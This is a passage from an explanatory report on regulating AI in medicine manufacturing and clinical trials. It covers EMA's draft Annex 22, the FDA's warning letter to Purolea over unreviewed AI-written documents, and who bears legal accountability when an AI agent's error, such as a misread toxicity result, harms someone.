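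These are stronger reasons for caution than randomness. A company can set a language model to choose the most probable word each time, which removes most of the variation but leaves the false statements. Drug makers already manage variable processes, including work done by people. Drapeau proposes approving a particular person to use a particular version of a system for one defined task, after testing whether that person catches specific errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact. A new version or task would require a new assessment.

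The dispute is partly about whether another check would catch a language model's error. If a model summarises old deviation reports for an investigator who then reads the originals, the investigator would probably notice a mistake in the summary. If the model instead checks the batch record and finds no deviations, it might have missed two hours in a warm room that make the tablets lose strength six months later. The tablets would still pass the laboratory tests, and the Qualified Person would have no reason to look further. A rule based on impact and detectability could allow the first use and prohibit the second, and McGhee reports that the drafters are considering language of this kind. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a ban, because inspectors would have to judge each company's argument about its own safeguards.

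### The 2026 workshop and the status of the draft

EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and the drafting group met privately on the second to review the contributions. The workshop questions listed on EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page include how reliably technical safeguards can catch invented data, how much human oversight those safeguards still require, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever safeguards a company adds.

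EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of industry associations, whose members want to use the technology, as leaders of all six topics. Academics and regulators were also invited. The agenda sets aside 35 minutes for human oversight and accountability, plus 20 for questions. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report.

EMA may well relax the exclusion. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafters would decide whether to base the rules on a model's impact and risks instead of on whether its output is deterministic. The interview came out a month before the workshop, and neither it nor the list of questions commits EMA to a change.

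Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors' work plan is to give the European Commission a final text by then, so publication could slip into 2027 even if the inspectors finish on time. Until the final text is published, the exclusion is a proposal, but manufacturers still have to meet the existing GMP rules on computer systems.

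### The FDA's warning to Purolea

The FDA has used its existing GMP rules against a company that relied on AI. In October 2025, its investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes insects, filth and leaves in the factory. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

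Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA found that the company had not properly reviewed these documents and cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. Purolea had also sold drugs without first showing that its process reliably made what it was supposed to make, a requirement known as process validation. The company replied that it didn't know about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

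Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

Errors in these documents can undermine every later release decision. If a specification leaves out a necessary test for microbes, a contaminated batch can still meet it. The FDA did not establish that AI caused Purolea's missing tests, and the insects in the factory would have broken the rules even if the company had used no software. The case is therefore little evidence of how often AI causes errors at well-run companies, but they have the same duty to review.

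The FDA allows a company to use AI to write a specification if the quality unit reviews the result. But under Europe's draft Annex 22, an inspector could consider a specification critical to product quality and object to the use of a language model to write it, even with careful review.

The warning letter to Purolea was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Morgan Lewis, a law firm, explains in *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) that earlier letters dealt with whether AI products were themselves medical devices. Purolea's letter therefore appears to be the first to criticise a drug manufacturer for relying on AI output without adequate review. Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted by NutraIngredients, advises that staff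 should be able to defend what a quality document requires and why, a standard that Purolea's explanation for the missing validation would not meet.

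## Who is accountable when a decision causes harm

When Purolea's AI agent failed to mention a legal requirement, the FDA addressed its warning letter to the company. An AI agent can't lose a licence, pay compensation or go to prison for such an omission.

Being accountable can mean doing a task, having authority to stop it, having to explain it afterwards, or bearing the legal consequences. These often fall to different people. In the Toronto campaign, the agent chose which samples to measure, and the researcher could stop it. The log records what the agent did, but only the researcher could explain why 20 injections seemed a reasonable limit. If the campaign had injured someone, the university would probably have faced the claim, because employers are usually liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

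The table compares six roles. The entries for the investigator and sponsor describe US rules, and the entry for the Qualified Person describes EU rules. The rules for the other roles vary by country.

| Role | Source of duty | Independence | Power to stop | Required records | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory operator | Employment contract, safety law, the laboratory's own rules | Often wants the results | Can halt the equipment | Few for ordinary research, more for hazardous work | Discipline at work; prosecution or a civil claim in serious cases |
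| AI developer | Contracts, product law, the EU AI Act for some systems | Supplies the system | Can withdraw the software, but usually can't see the experiment | Technical documents and logs, if the AI Act's high-risk rules cover the system | Compensation claims, fines |
| Trial investigator | Federal rules and a signed Form 1572 | The sponsor usually pays for the work | Can take a patient off the drug | Case histories, consent forms, use of the drug | Disqualification, civil claims, prosecution for false statements |
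| Sponsor | Federal rules | Wants the drug to succeed | Can stop the whole trial | Drug shipments, safety reports, investigators' financial interests | Clinical hold, civil claims, prosecution |
| Qualified Person | EU directive and national law | Works for the manufacturer, which can't overrule a refusal | Can refuse to certify a batch | Register of certified batches | Suspension, professional discipline, prosecution under national law |
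| Manufacturer | GMP rules, its licence, product liability law | Sells the medicine | Can stop production and recall batches | Production, testing and complaint records | Seizure of products, loss of licence, fines, compensation claims |

None of the six is fully independent, but medicine does more to expose conflicts of interest. US federal regulations (eCFR) require an investigator to disclose their financial interests to the sponsor and report relevant changes until a year after the study ends. A laboratory operator whose career depends on a campaign usually has no similar duty.

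### What a trial investigator signs

An investigator must sign Form FDA 1572 before a sponsor lets them join a trial under a US application to test a new drug. The form gives the investigator's qualifications and names the trial's sites, laboratories, ethics committee and assisting doctors. The investigator promises to conduct or supervise the trial personally, follow the protocol, report side effects to the sponsor, and make sure colleagues know their duties. The investigator must notify the sponsor before changing the protocol, unless the change is necessary to protect participants.

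FDA's *Information Sheet Guidance for Sponsors, Clinical Investigators, and IRBs* (2010) advises investigators to sign the Statement of Investigator (Form FDA 1572) only after they have read and understood the protocol and the available information about the drug. A wilfully false statement on the form is a crime. The investigator gives the form to the sponsor, which doesn't have to send it to the FDA. Each new protocol requires a new signed form.

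One signature can therefore cover thousands of later decisions, much like the approval of a campaign's limits in a self-driving laboratory. But the investigator also promises to supervise whatever follows. The researcher in Toronto approved limits but signed no such commitment.

Clinical trial investigators delegate much of their work, but FDA's *Investigator Responsibilities* (2009) holds them accountable for violations that result from poor supervision, even if the staff are highly experienced or work for another company. Each site should have one identifiable investigator in charge, who keeps a list of the people doing important tasks, with their training and dates of involvement. FDA inspectors have found unqualified staff judging side effects, deciding who could join a trial and obtaining consent. The guidance warns that supervision can suffer when an investigator works remotely, runs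 several studies at once or has an overworked team. Operators of autonomous laboratories often work under similar conditions.

The guidance predates AI agents and assumes that people do the delegated work. An agent has no medical licence or formal training to put on the list, so the FDA's advice about outside laboratories may be more useful. Investigators should check whether an outside laboratory's results fit the patient's condition and look reasonable individually and as a group, and document that check. If they suspect an error, they should contact the sponsor immediately. A doctor could treat an agent's assessment of a blood test the same way.

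The FDA can disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false information. The investigator can explain the conduct and ask for a hearing. Disqualification bars them from studies supporting applications for any product the FDA regulates, including food and tobacco, until the agency reinstates them. The FDA also re-examines applications that contain their data. One careless approval of an AI recommendation would probably not lead to disqualification, because it is neither repeated nor deliberate.

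### When a sponsor contracts the work out

Sponsors often hire contract research organisations to run their trials, as TeGenero did in London and Bial did in Rennes. Under US rules, a sponsor can transfer some or all of its legal obligations to such a company, but only in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some obligations, it keeps any that the document doesn't list. A contractor that fails to meet an obligation it has taken on faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would.

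The international standard for clinical trials, E6(R3), comes from ICH, a council of drug regulators and industry associations. It states that sponsors and investigators retain overall responsibility for work they hand to others and should oversee that work. If a trial has several sponsors and their agreement doesn't assign a responsibility, all of them share it.

These default rules matter when a sponsor rents AI software. Suppose an agent sorting incoming safety reports misclassifies a case of liver failure. The software company has probably agreed only to supply a working service, so the sponsor keeps its legal duty to review safety evidence, even if no employee read the report. Autonomous laboratories could adopt a similar default by naming one person responsible for any task that the project's plan doesn't assign.

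### Electronic signatures and audit trails

To hold someone responsible for a decision, an investigator or court needs to know who made it. The US rules in 21 CFR Part 11 cover electronic records that other FDA regulations require. Part 11 requires secure audit trails in which the computer records the time of each entry or change. A change must not hide the earlier version. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.

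Each electronic signature must belong to one person, and nobody else may reuse it. A signature that doesn't use biometrics, such as a fingerprint, needs two parts, typically a user name and a password. Companies must have written policies that hold people accountable for actions taken under their signatures.

The Toronto campaign's injection limit changed from 20 to 30 without a new approval. Under these rules, the record would have shown both numbers, who made the change and when. Part 11 would also make it hard to justify letting an agent sign with a researcher's account, because the record could then list a researcher who was asleep at the time as the signer. But exploratory laboratory work usually falls outside Part 11. Since 2003 the FDA has also said it will use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, although companies must still meet record-keeping duties in other rules.

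A valid signature doesn't show that anyone read the document. After the first signature in a continuous session, Part 11 allows a person to sign again with only one of the signature's two components, so someone could approve dozens of AI-written reports in a few minutes. A useful audit trail would also record which data the reviewer opened and for how long. This wouldn't prove that the reviewer understood the data, but it would show if they approved a report without opening it.

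### Personal liability for Qualified Persons and executives

In the EU, a Qualified Person takes on personal risk each time they certify a batch of medicine. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a member state can suspend them as soon as it opens proceedings against them for neglecting their duties. National law determines whether they can also be prosecuted. A Qualified Person who relied on software to pass a batch would have a weak defence if they had never asked how the company tested the software.

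US law can also hold people responsible who are much further from the decision. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, after FDA inspectors found that rodents had contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. He was fined $50 on each of five counts. The company had about 36,000 employees, and Park had delegated sanitation to others. But the FDA had already warned him about similar problems at a Philadelphia warehouse, so he had reason to doubt that the delegation was working.

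The court's rule is called the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Prosecutors must show that an executive's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation, and that they failed to do so. They don't have to show that the executive took part in the violation or knew about it. An executive can argue in defense that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

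The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies to food and drug law, including the sale of drugs made in breach of good manufacturing practice. Suppose an AI agent omits a necessary test for microbes from a specification, the quality unit doesn't notice, and the company sells contaminated medicine. An executive with authority over quality could face prosecution without ever having seen the specification. A first offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of a year in prison. Prison sentences are rare, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month terms for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

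Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, executives can be punished for violations of food and drug law they didn't know about. This gives them a reason to ask how staff check AI output and to pay for enough reviewers. It may seem unfair, but if ignorance were a complete defence, executives would have a reason to avoid learning about problems. The doctrine has no direct equivalent for most autonomous laboratories, because an accident in exploratory research doesn't usually break food and drug law.

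### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it in a safe state. The appropriate oversight measures depend on the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

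Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company could therefore break the law by appointing a reviewer who lacked the authority to say no.

Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

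Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Developers therefore have little official detail on how to meet Article 14.

The Act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university that builds an agent only to choose its experiments can rely on this exemption. The exemption probably doesn't cover a general-purpose agent that a laboratory rents, because the developer didn't make it solely for research. A separate exemption covers research on AI systems before their release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

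Even without an exemption, Article 14 would apply to few autonomous laboratories, because choosing chemistry experiments is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It could apply if the AI were a safety component in certain regulated products. A research agent could also lose its exemption if a hospital started using it to choose treatments. Most laboratories will have no legal duty to follow Article 14, but they will be able to use it as a checklist for oversight.

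### Software under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will have a more direct effect when someone is injured. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must apply it from 9 December. As of August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

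The directive covers AI systems whether they run on a customer's computer or in the cloud. A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free open-source software that its developers supply non-commercially, as many university groups do. But if a company builds that software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim against the company.

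The definition of a product includes files that enable machines to make physical objects, such as a design for a 3D printer. A file that instructs a robot to synthesise a drug seems to qualify too. Information itself is not a product, however, and it may be hard to decide whether an AI-written report is a product or just information.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The European Union states in the directive's introductory recitals that a manufacturer remains liable for harmful behaviour if it designed the product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. An AI developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that it didn't foresee what an agent would do. It can try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but countries can restrict this defence. Reed Smith reports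 that Finland excludes it and Hungary limits it for medicines.

The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be difficult with a complex AI system. Under the directive, once the person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can try to rebut that presumption.

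An injured person can generally bring a claim up to ten years after the company put the product on the market, or up to 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. The AI Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. A company that deletes its logs that early could have trouble defending a claim about a decision made years before.

The directive lets people claim compensation for death, injury and damage to their property, except property used only for work. A technician burned by a defective laboratory robot could claim compensation, but the laboratory couldn't claim under the directive for its ruined samples.

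### A misread toxicity result

Suppose a company's agent summarises a rat study of a new drug. The rats tolerated 5 milligrams per kilogram, but 20 milligrams damaged their livers. The agent confuses the two groups and reports 20 as the highest harmless dose. An operator approves the summary, and it goes to the team choosing the first human dose.

With the same divisors as in the earlier rat example, 6.2 for body size and 10 for safety, the correct and mistaken starting doses for a person weighing 60 kilograms are

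$$\frac{5}{6.2 \times 10} \times 60 \approx 5 \text{ mg}, \qquad \frac{20}{6.2 \times 10} \times 60 \approx 19 \text{ mg}$$

The dose is four times too high, so the margin is 2.5-fold instead of the intended tenfold. The first participant is more sensitive to the drug than the rats were and suffers liver damage. The trial takes place in the United States.

| Person or body | Chance to stop the error | What they would answer for |
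|---|---|---|
| Operator | Comparing the summary with the liver results | The approval, mainly to their employer |
| Study director and quality assurance unit | Comparing the study report with the original data | The report's accuracy; the FDA can disqualify the testing facility |
| Sponsor | Checking the figure behind the starting dose | The dose, the information sent to investigators, and probably most of the compensation claim |
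| FDA and ethics committee | Refusing the trial, if the documents revealed the mismatch | The quality of their review, though claims against the FDA rarely succeed |
| Investigator | Questioning the dose, or withholding further doses when symptoms appear | The participant's care and prompt reporting |
| AI developer | Testing the agent on similar studies and warning of known errors | Its contract with the company, and possibly a negligence or product claim |

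The operator had the first chance to catch the error, but the quality assurance unit should have had the best chance, because good laboratory practice requires it to check that the final report reflects the original data. If the company sent the agent's summary straight to the dosing team, nobody downstream would have had the benefit of that check. In that case, the sponsor's managers would be more responsible than the operator for allowing the shortcut.

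The investigator received the wrong figure from the sponsor and probably couldn't have discovered the error. The investigator would bear more responsibility if they saw signs of liver damage and gave a second dose anyway. An investigator must immediately report any serious adverse event to the sponsor, with an assessment of whether the drug could have caused it. A Qualified Person or quality unit that released the capsules would not be at fault if each capsule contained what its label stated.

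Before paying compensation, the sponsor might argue that 5 milligrams would have injured this participant too. The participant's lawyer would need medical evidence that the higher dose caused an injury that 5 milligrams would not have. In the United States, the consent form for a trial with more than minimal risk must explain whether compensation is available, but federal rules don't generally require the sponsor to provide it. The form can't ask participants to give up their right to sue for negligence.

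EU countries must have a compensation system for trial injuries, such as compulsory insurance, and in some of these countries the participant wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The participant might also sue the AI developer under the new directive if the agent went on the market after 8 December 2026. If the agent was defective, the developer would owe the same amount even if a third party, such as the operator, also made a mistake.

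The developer could argue that the agent only produced information and that people chose the dose. The participant could reply that the software was defective because it misread the data. Both arguments are plausible, and courts have not yet settled the question under the new directive. The developer's case would be weaker if the agent had sent the dose directly to an infusion pump, because the software would have caused the injury without a person deciding on the dose.

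### Whether a named reviewer only takes the blame

Critics of human oversight worry that companies will appoint a person to approve an AI system's decisions mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator in the example could easily end up in this position. If the approval screen showed only "highest harmless dose: 20 mg/kg", even a careful toxicologist could not have found the error there.

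A 2018 crash in Arizona shows that the concern is realistic. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although US accident investigators found that its poor supervision of drivers and weak safety culture had contributed to the crash. The driver had some control, but Uber had chosen a system that depended on one person staying alert through long, uneventful drives.

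Sharing a responsibility among everyone is also dangerous, because each person can assume that someone else is dealing with it. In Rennes, nobody had the specific job of asking about the volunteer in hospital before the other volunteers received their sixth dose. Making the company pay compensation afterwards doesn't solve this, because someone still has to telephone the hospital before the next dose.

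It makes sense to hold a person accountable only for decisions they can control. A reviewer needs the original data, enough time and knowledge to assess it, and the authority to refuse without being punished. Article 26 of the AI Act requires much of this for high-risk systems, and the *Park* doctrine allows for cases where an executive was powerless. If a reviewer lacks the data, time, knowledge or authority, the manager who designed the review should answer for the resulting mistakes.

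In the example, the company could make the operator responsible for confirming that the agent had used the right data file, which takes a minute and needs no medical training. A named toxicologist would compare the harmless dose with the liver results. Besides approve and reject, the approval screen would also need a third button that lets a reviewer who cannot judge the result send it to someone who can.
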